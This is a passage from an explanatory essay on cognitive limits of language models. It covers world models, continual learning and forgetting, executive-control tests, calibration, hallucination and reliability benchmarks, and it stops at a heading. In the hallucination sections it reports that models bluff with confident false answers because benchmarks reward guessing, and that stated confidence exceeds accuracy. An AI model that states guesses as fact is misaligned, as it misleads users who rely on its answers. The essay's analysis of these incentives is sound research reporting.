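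A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples for this, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers also used a program that searches for the equation that best fits a set of numbers. From the network's forces, it found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and the formulas were complicated and made no physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law from the output of a comparison model that had access to the true masses and positions. Three LLMs of the time, including o3, also failed to recover the law when given some of the forces and asked for the rest.

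The network may not have needed the law to do well in training. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a network can predict positions without representing it. The transformer was also small and had trained only on orbits. The study is good evidence that a network can predict orbits without learning the law behind them, but not that networks are unable to learn such laws.

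### From good prediction to a correct model

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. The best experimental support comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could still work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position.

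The headache example shows why Sutskever's argument fails as a general rule. The figures of 58% and 62% could come from a pill that helps, as this one does, or from one that does harm. A system trained only on records of who took the pill and who recovered could predict new records perfectly but have no basis for predicting the result of a clinical trial. More varied data makes the argument stronger, because fewer wrong models fit all of it, but a system may still learn only what its task requires. For example, an Othello network that Vafa and colleagues tested in the orbit study tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves.

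The orbit study and Astra's success at tu93 are compatible because they concern different kinds of world model. The orbit network would have had to store the law in its weights as a by-product of predicting positions. Astra wrote its model of the game as code while it was playing, and corrected the code when its predictions were wrong. Its notes in other games were similarly explicit, for example "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The tu93 run is therefore good evidence that an LLM with suitable tools can build an accurate model of a small environment, whether or not its weights contain one.

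*Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, which Archana Warrier and colleagues published in October 2025, tests world models more directly. Human and AI players first explored a small grid environment without a goal. They then had to fill in a hidden part of the picture, reach a specified state, or notice when one of the rules had changed. Across 43 environments, 517 people did better than the three models tested, versions of Claude, Gemini and o3. Giving the models more computing power helped in only some environments.

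Those models are more than a year old, and the progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current ones would do much better. But the two tests measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 rewards only winning efficiently, so a player can get a perfect score by understanding just the rules needed to win. In the other test, a player who has to notice that a rule has changed can't know in advance which rules will matter.

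## Learning from few examples and remembering

A person who works out the rules of an unfamiliar game can usually still play it a week later, but a language model has to work out the rules again in its next conversation unless the software running it has saved something for it to reread.

People use the word "learning" for several processes. Training changes a model's weights and normally ends before customers use the model. In-context learning happens within one conversation, while the weights stay fixed. In 2024, for example, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after deployment without losing what was known before. Gemini did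 not do this, because it did not retain its ability to translate Kalamang after the conversation ended.

### How much language a child hears

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 12 trillion words, or roughly 120,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such figures, so the gap may be larger now.

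This ratio exaggerates the child's advantage. Only about half of Llama 3's text was general knowledge, and the rest was mostly mathematics and code, which few 13-year-olds know well. Children also learn by seeing and touching things and from people's replies. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from text. But children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight alone can't explain the gap.

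### Training on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years of life. In 2023, the best entries did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which was trained on more than a trillion tokens.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the strongest entries with people on grammar. The main test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep", and a model must give the correct sentence a higher probability. The best model was right 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%.

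The best model was trained partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, an advantage that listeners lack. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, reached 75% with 100 million words. Entrants could also train on the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the organisers have limited this to ten passes, which still allows up to a billion words of training, counting repeats.

The models did much worse on rare constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first "is" would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this mistake, even though they seldom hear such questions. Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Versions of GPT-2 trained on 10 to 50 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions.

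Arranging the text from simple to complex rarely helped, and transcripts of people talking to children were not consistently better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that children and these models learn differently, and conclude that the competition neither proves nor refutes Chomsky's argument.

In-context learning seems to need far more than 100 million words of training text. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing the models with prompts alone, instead of training them further for each test, but concluded that 100 million words or fewer were too little for reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A frontier model can learn a new task from a few examples, but only because it has already trained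 on far more text than any person hears.

### What evolution might supply

One reply is that the comparison with children is unfair because children start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Pretraining may therefore correspond to evolution and childhood together.

The size of the genome limits how much this can explain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, or roughly 750 megabytes. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would take nearly 1,500 times as much space at one byte per parameter. Evolution can't have stored anything like an LLM's knowledge in the genome. It can't have supplied English vocabulary either, since a baby from anywhere can learn any language.

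Evolution could, however, have given children an efficient way of learning and some expectations about what to look for, such as phrases nested inside other phrases. This plausibly explains why children need so little data. To make LLMs as efficient, developers would still have to discover what evolution built in or find a substitute for it.

### Why new learning erases old

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 6 and 8 + 1. Once it had learned them all, they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2. After one round of the new training, it could no longer answer the old sums properly, though it went on to learn the new ones. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

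McCloskey and Cohen also used a neural network to repeat a memory experiment in which people had learned one list of word pairs and then another. After learning the second list, people could still recall about half of the first, but the network retained almost none of it after the same amount of training. Researchers call the network's loss catastrophic forgetting.

A network with three weights, a, b and s, is enough to show the cause. Suppose its output is a + s for question A and b + s for question B. The correct answers are 2 for A and 3 for B.

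| | a | b | s | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| After further training on B only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 (wrong) | 3 (right) |

The answer to B was 2 too low, so training raised b and s by 1 each. The answer to A also uses s, so it changed too. The error measure covered only B, so training did not correct the new error in A. The network can answer both questions correctly (for example, with a = 1, b = 2 and s = 1), and training that alternates between them will find weights that do so.

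The same thing happens in language models, where most weights contribute to many different outputs. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small language model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 89%.

Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of the forgetting, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. People may do something similar in their sleep. Fellous and colleagues note that the brain updates and consolidates memories every day without disturbing older ones much.

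### How developers work around forgetting

The simplest way to avoid overwriting weights is to keep the whole history in the context window. The harness sends the model each new message along with everything before it, so the model can use any earlier detail. But standard attention compares every token with all those before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The window can also fill up. A million-token window holds about 750,000 words, which some children hear in less than six weeks.

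Retrieval keeps most of the history outside the context window. The harness saves notes or old conversations, and a separate network converts each one into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a request arrives, the harness converts it in the same way, finds the saved texts whose lists are closest and adds them to the context. Suppose an agent learns that Priya can't eat peanuts, and a month later somebody asks it to order satay for the team. The agent will avoid ordering her a dish with peanuts only if it saved the fact, the search matches the satay request to the note about peanuts, and the model uses the note.

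Developers also retrain their models periodically on newer text, usually mixed with older text. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge was about five months out of date when it came out. Retraining also gives every customer the same update, so a model won't learn one company's filing system this way unless the developer trains it on that company's records.

### Changing weights after deployment

Some researchers are trying to find safe and useful ways to make lasting changes to a model's weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and software then trains a small set of added weights on these notes. The researchers test the model on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. Reinforcement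 learning rewards notes that lead to more correct answers.

Before training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, but training on SEAL's notes raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than training on notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. However, SEAL did not solve forgetting, and the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on more of them.

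Lin and colleagues had more success at reducing forgetting. Their model had a large table of memory slots, and each token used only a few of them. To teach it a fact, they updated only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned as many new facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but its general-knowledge score fell by 11% instead of 89%.

In nested learning, which Google researchers presented in November 2025, different parts of a network change at different speeds. Some weights adjust every few tokens and others only rarely, so the network can learn recent details without disturbing older knowledge. Hope, a nested learning model with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 57.2% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 52.3% for a transformer of the same size. An earlier Google design, Titans, had already reached 56.8%. These tests measure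 general ability, so they are weak evidence that Hope could remember what it learned while in use months earlier.

### Tests of memory and learning on the job

GPT-4 and GPT-5 got none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain AGI score. Of these points, 4 are for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In one task, the model must recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. In another, it must format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed that week. Newer benchmarks test whether an agent improves with practice, whatever kind of memory it uses.

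Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested agents on series of related tasks in six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing column names, and scores better if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers compare each agent with the same agent starting afresh on every task:

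gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, so its gain is 25%. The table shows the average gains for three models with two kinds of memory.

| Model | Full history in context | Model's own running notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
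| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The 25.4% was the best result in the study. Notes were worse than the full history for two of the models and slightly better for Gemini, though Gemini's difference is within the margin of error. Mem0, a retrieval system, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, about the same as the full history. Asawa and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how much of the possible gain a new employee would achieve.

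Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tested both AI agents and people on 20 text games they wrote with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times with fixed weights, keeping whatever records their harness allowed. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The researchers put all scores on a common scale.

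| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students beat every agent. But they picked those students by their best attempts, which favours lucky people, while the agents' figures are averages over repeated runs. The average student must have had a lower best score than the top five, so both Opus models did better than the average student on this measure. The top three students in each game still varied their strategies more than the agents did, and after a setback they set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

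In half of the games, the characters or layout changed between attempts but the underlying rule stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per attempt in these games, compared with 4.9 in versions where nothing changed. The difference was much smaller for Opus 5, which improved by 3.5 points per attempt with the changes and 4.1 without them. Some weaker agents had remembered which menu position worked rather than why it worked.

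A model can do well while learning a task but less well when tested on it afterward. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 outperformed people during the learning phase, but its performance dropped significantly in the test that followed, while people's changed much less. Not all models had this weakness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the familiar part of the test.

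### Whether notes are enough

One argument for external notes is that people depend on them too. Accountants, for example, aren't expected to memorise every invoice. Notes also have advantages over changing a model's weights. People can read them, correct them and delete them on request. A thousand copies of an agent can share a note immediately, and the note still works if the company switches models. A model whose weights keep changing may also drift from the version its developer tested for safety.

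*Learn2Play Bench* supports this side, since agents with fixed weights learned unfamiliar rules and applied them in later attempts. Memory made a large difference. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 31.9 when it kept no memory between attempts and 48.0 when it had the full records of earlier ones.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the opposing case in a June 2025 essay, using an example in which each student gets one attempt at playing the saxophone, then leaves while the teacher writes instructions for the next student. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became, because much of the skill comes from practice and can't be put into words. Models have a similar problem with pictures if, as Chen and colleagues argued, they lose details they can't express in language.

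Notes can also preserve mistakes. In one of the games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a model kept condensing its written memory. The memory helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with no memory. Updating the model's weights instead wouldn't necessarily avoid this, since a wrong conclusion would be harder to find and remove from weights than from notes.

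Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to record. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large without memory failed every attempt at 84 of 97 tasks. It solved 22 of those 84 when it learned from instruction, but only 5 when it learned from experience. Its weights were fixed in both cases, so better lessons can help a great deal without retraining.

Notes are probably enough for facts, preferences and procedures that somebody can write down, provided the agent records the right things and finds them again. Patel's argument is stronger for skills such as judging a medical scan or controlling a robot's grip, where a written description leaves out most of what is learned through practice. Asawa and colleagues hope to add weight-updating methods to their benchmark, which would allow a direct comparison on the same tasks.

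## Controlling attention and judging one's own knowledge

Executive control includes keeping to a goal, suppressing a habitual response, and switching rules when the old one stops working. For example, an agent that has saved a note about Priya's peanut allergy still has to act on it when a colleague asks for satay. In people, damage to the front of the brain can weaken executive control. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes patients who, when they failed to find their way to a new destination, often ended up somewhere familiar.

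Researchers who test LLMs for metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, mostly check whether a model can distinguish its knowledge from its guesses.

Psychologists treat executive control as a kind of attention. A transformer's attention is a weighted average over tokens, and the network has no separate component for maintaining and enforcing a goal. Researchers disagree about whether training can produce executive control without such a component.

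### Naming the colour of a word

In a Stroop test, the word RED might appear in blue ink, and the right answer is "blue". Adults read so automatically that they slow down and occasionally say "red". LLMs are also trained much more on reading words than on naming colours.

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, June 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of lists of colour words and asked them to name the colour each word was written in. When no word's colour matched its meaning, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude got 76% right with 20 words and 24% with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. People stay about 95% accurate for up to an hour.

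PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that when lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy for the mismatched words fell almost to zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, puts GPT-4o's accuracy at 1% with 20 or 40 words, a figure that probably comes from the mixed lists. The models were nearly perfect on strings of coloured Xs, so they could see the colours and keep their place in a list. The meaning of the words must have caused most of the errors.

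Patel and his colleagues argue that a person's goal can block the habit of reading from the start, whereas a transformer can only give that habit less weight. They also ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025 and found only slight improvements. Those models are now more than a year old too.

Models that wrote and ran code tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel told Dolan that using code avoids the test, just as a person could avoid it by blurring their vision. He also said that models could probably manage longer lists with more training data, but that this would reflect practice at one task rather than general control.

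### Fifty-four open models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. It tested no closed models, and 51 of the 54 models answered without writing out any reasoning.

One of the tests was the n-back, in which letters appear one at a time. In the 2-back version, the player says whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. After G and V, a second G is a match. A second V would be a lure, because it repeats a letter from the wrong position.

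The table shows this test and three others. In the flanker test, the player gives the direction of the middle arrow in a row. In go/no-go, the player responds to one colour and holds back for another. The last column covers the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
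| Flanker: extra errors when the other arrows conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: responses to the wrong colour | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| 2-back: "match" for ordinary non-matching letters | 7.1% | 32.8% | 42.2% |

The Stroop row is evidence against a fixed limit in the transformer architecture, because the larger models were also transformers and came close to the human result. But this version of the test gave the colour as a written label and presented one word at a time, so the result doesn't show that the models could get through a picture of 40 words.

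In the n-back task, both people and models said "match" more often for lures than for ordinary letters, but the models raised far more false alarms on ordinary letters than people did. The models also hardly distinguished true matches from lures. The rates at which they said "match" to each differed by 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. Forgetting can't explain this, because the earlier letters stayed in the context window. Some models may have misunderstood the task, which earlier researchers found to be a common problem. The three models that wrote out their reasoning were the only ones that separated matches from lures better than people, and none of them had more than 14 billion parameters.

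*Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) suggested that the transformer's attention mechanism might cause n-back errors. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), which examined the internal activity of three families of models, points to a different cause. On most of the matches that a model missed, the attention calculations that mattered for the task had picked out the right letter, but information about other letters then corrupted the answer. Sharpening the attention made almost no difference, while suppressing the identity of the other letters helped nearly every model. A transformer's attention mechanism can therefore work even when the model fails at attention in the psychologist's sense. A longer context window doesn't solve the problem either, since *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that it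 did not directly help models handle interfering items.

### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures rule switching. For example, a player must match a card with two red triangles to one of four others, which show one red circle, two green stars, three yellow triangles and four blue crosses. The player tries colour, picks the red circle and learns that this is wrong. That leaves shape and number for the next card. After several correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

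In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models and 11 people a benchmark called NeuroCognition, which includes this test. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row. Each completed rule earned 5 divided by the number of guesses, so eight guesses earned 0.63. People averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could.

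The best models matched or beat people when the cards were described in text, but models did worse with pictures. With pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out, and both are failures of executive control.

Another NeuroCognition test has the player open boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. People's main difficulty was remembering where they had looked, and a record of past moves raised their average score from 0.90 to 0.98. GPT-5 had that record throughout but scored only 0.63 with pictures alone. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that LLMs struggle to manipulate information they already have. For GPT-5, the jump suggests a narrower problem, because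 it used the information well once it was in text. The human baseline is rough because it comes from only 11 people, and the models date from 2025.

### Confidence and correctness

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, but only 70 are right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and anyone who trusted the stated confidence would get 30 errors instead of the expected 10.

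The model could fix its calibration by claiming 70% every time, but that wouldn't show which 30 answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always claims the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

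Hou and colleagues tested people and AI models on two-option general-knowledge questions. People answered 72.2% correctly, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The models answered 65.9% correctly, with an average confidence of 85.9%. The models' confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.71 for people, though the nine largest models reached about 0.69.

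The researchers then looked at the probabilities the models gave to the two options instead of the confidence they stated. In the 41 models where these probabilities were easiest to read, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than people's stated confidence. The models therefore had usable information about whether an answer was right, but their stated confidence reflected little of it. Ackerman's game showed a similar weakness in models that couldn't write out their reasoning.

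Hou and colleagues also let models bet on their answers, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, always bet low even though it was right 86.7% of the time. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most models kept choosing the same letter, so the bets mostly measured a preference for a label.

### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

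Their explanation starts with pretraining. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a network can't work out a birthday its training text never mentioned. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new to the sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

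Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result about using a model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid and false statements. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate when it writes statements is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting. A model that missorts 10% would then write false statements at least about 20% of the time, even if its training text contained no errors. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid this, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

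Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model therefore gets a higher expected score by guessing, even if it picks someone's birthday at random and has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 4 of them right.

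| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point, a guess earns p − (1 − p) points on average, where p is the probability that the model is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Deducting 9 points for each error would raise that threshold to 90%.

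*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the well-known benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks because they think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others.

### How often models admit ignorance

OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, look much like the example of Models A and B. Its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, but a ranking by accuracy would place it below o4-mini.

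A more recent result is less encouraging. The website Live in the Future reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered a record 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. But it gave false answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a share known as its hallucination rate. Out of every 100 questions, it answered roughly 38 falsely and declined to answer about five. OpenAI has released several models since then, so this isn't a measure of GPT-6.2.

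Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They acknowledge that search, other tools and human feedback help, but say hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art models.

### Missing abilities or the wrong incentives

Incentives explain much of why models bluff. But changing the scoring would achieve little unless models had some internal sign of what they know, because a model with the same confidence in every answer could only answer everything or nothing. The token probabilities in *CogBattery* suggest that many models do have such a sign. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

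However, three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming benchmarks is convenient for an AI developer. A company can penalise false answers in its own training even if public rankings reward guessing.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also repeat common human misconceptions. A model may be confident in a misconception and give the same wrong answer every time rather than guessing, so neither penalizing guesses nor checking for consistent answers would catch the error. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". Better incentives wouldn't have taught it to count the letters, though they might have led it to decline to answer.

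Scoring rules explain much less about weak executive control, since no common benchmark rewards false alarms on the n-back. The weakness looks real when models answer without written reasoning, and larger models don't reliably overcome it. Written reasoning seems to help a lot, although the evidence from *CogBattery* comes from only three small models. Patel treats written reasoning as avoiding the Stroop test, which is reasonable for measuring how well a system suppresses a habit unaided. But people often rehearse the letters silently during an n-back test, and psychologists don't usually consider that cheating. Tests without written reasoning are a poor guide to how a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning is always on, will perform in use.

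## Reliability and long, open-ended work

If a model can't identify its own wrong answers, its user has to check for them. One error in 50 answers is a minor problem for someone who reads every reply, but a serious one for a company that lets an agent take hundreds of steps unsupervised.

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, and reliability is how consistently it succeeds. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that researchers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. A model might be reliable for a programmer but not for someone who wants it to read photographs of gas meters.

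### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this distinction in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some in text and some with pictures. In one, the model has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

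The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. On the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The best model passed 92.4% of the families on this measure, and 100% when one success was enough. The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Some smaller models scored far lower, down to 18.6%, although they succeeded at least once on nearly every family.

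To pass 92.4% of families with independent errors, the best model would need to get about 99.5% of single attempts right (the sixteenth root of 0.924). But the top five models got only 96–98% right. With independent errors, a model that is right 98% of the time would pass just 72% of families (0.98¹⁶), so the errors must cluster. If the best model was right 98% of the time, it got about a quarter of the attempts wrong in the 7.6% of families it failed. Clustered errors are easier to manage than scattered ones if the user knows where they occur.

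Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, which fits the earlier finding that written reasoning helps little with following a tangled line.

Kelly and colleagues say most people can complete the tasks, but their headline results include no score for people. The reviewers who selected the prompts judged whether each was easy to solve without expertise and whether a frontier model's failure would look absurd, but these judgments aren't a human baseline. Even if 95% of people could answer each question, many would make at least one mistake in 16 attempts. An earlier test, ReliabilityBench (2024), recorded human success rates. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), 189 people in the US and UK took it, but the dataset has no results for individuals,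 so it can't show how consistent any one person was.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt for Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability, which needs a representative sample of what users ask. The exam is closer to a search for faults, so models probably fail less often on ordinary questions than on the exam. It will also keep changing, because Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

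### Whether errors compound

Long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. In 2023, Yann LeCun made a version of this argument about tokens, concluding that long answers from LLMs were bound to go wrong.

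The same formula implies that small improvements in accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

LeCun's critics reply that a single error rarely ruins a task, because an agent can notice and correct it, just as programmers often fix a first attempt that fails a test. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Recovery depends on the agent getting a clear sign that something is wrong and on the mistake being reversible. When code fails a test, the agent can see the failure and change the code, but an email sent to the wrong client gives no clear sign of the mistake and can't be taken back.

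An agent's past mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that LLMs became less accurate at a simple repetitive task when the context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take, or estimates the time if nobody has done the task. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

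chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so b is about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 71% chance of success on a task that takes a person an hour and a 28% chance on one that takes 24 hours.

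If errors compounded at a constant rate, success would halve each time task length increased by the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. GPT-5 shows the same pattern less strongly. Its 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, where small errors add up until they cross a threshold, the ratio would be about 0.66, which is even further from the measurements.

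Compared with the constant-rate prediction, the models failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones. Recovery from errors could explain why they failed less often than predicted on long tasks. Both differences could also arise because tasks vary in ways unrelated to length. For example, a model may complete a ten-hour job built from familiar parts but fail a ten-minute one that requires reading a diagram. A 50% success rate may therefore mean that the model nearly always succeeds at half the tasks and nearly always fails at the others, in which case running it again won't help much.

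The slow decline also means that a model with a long 50% horizon isn't necessarily dependable on shorter tasks. The curve for Opus 4.5 implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though that estimate is too far from the middle of the data to be taken literally. Even so, a business that needs 99% reliability can't get it by choosing tasks a little shorter than the published horizon.

### The newest horizons

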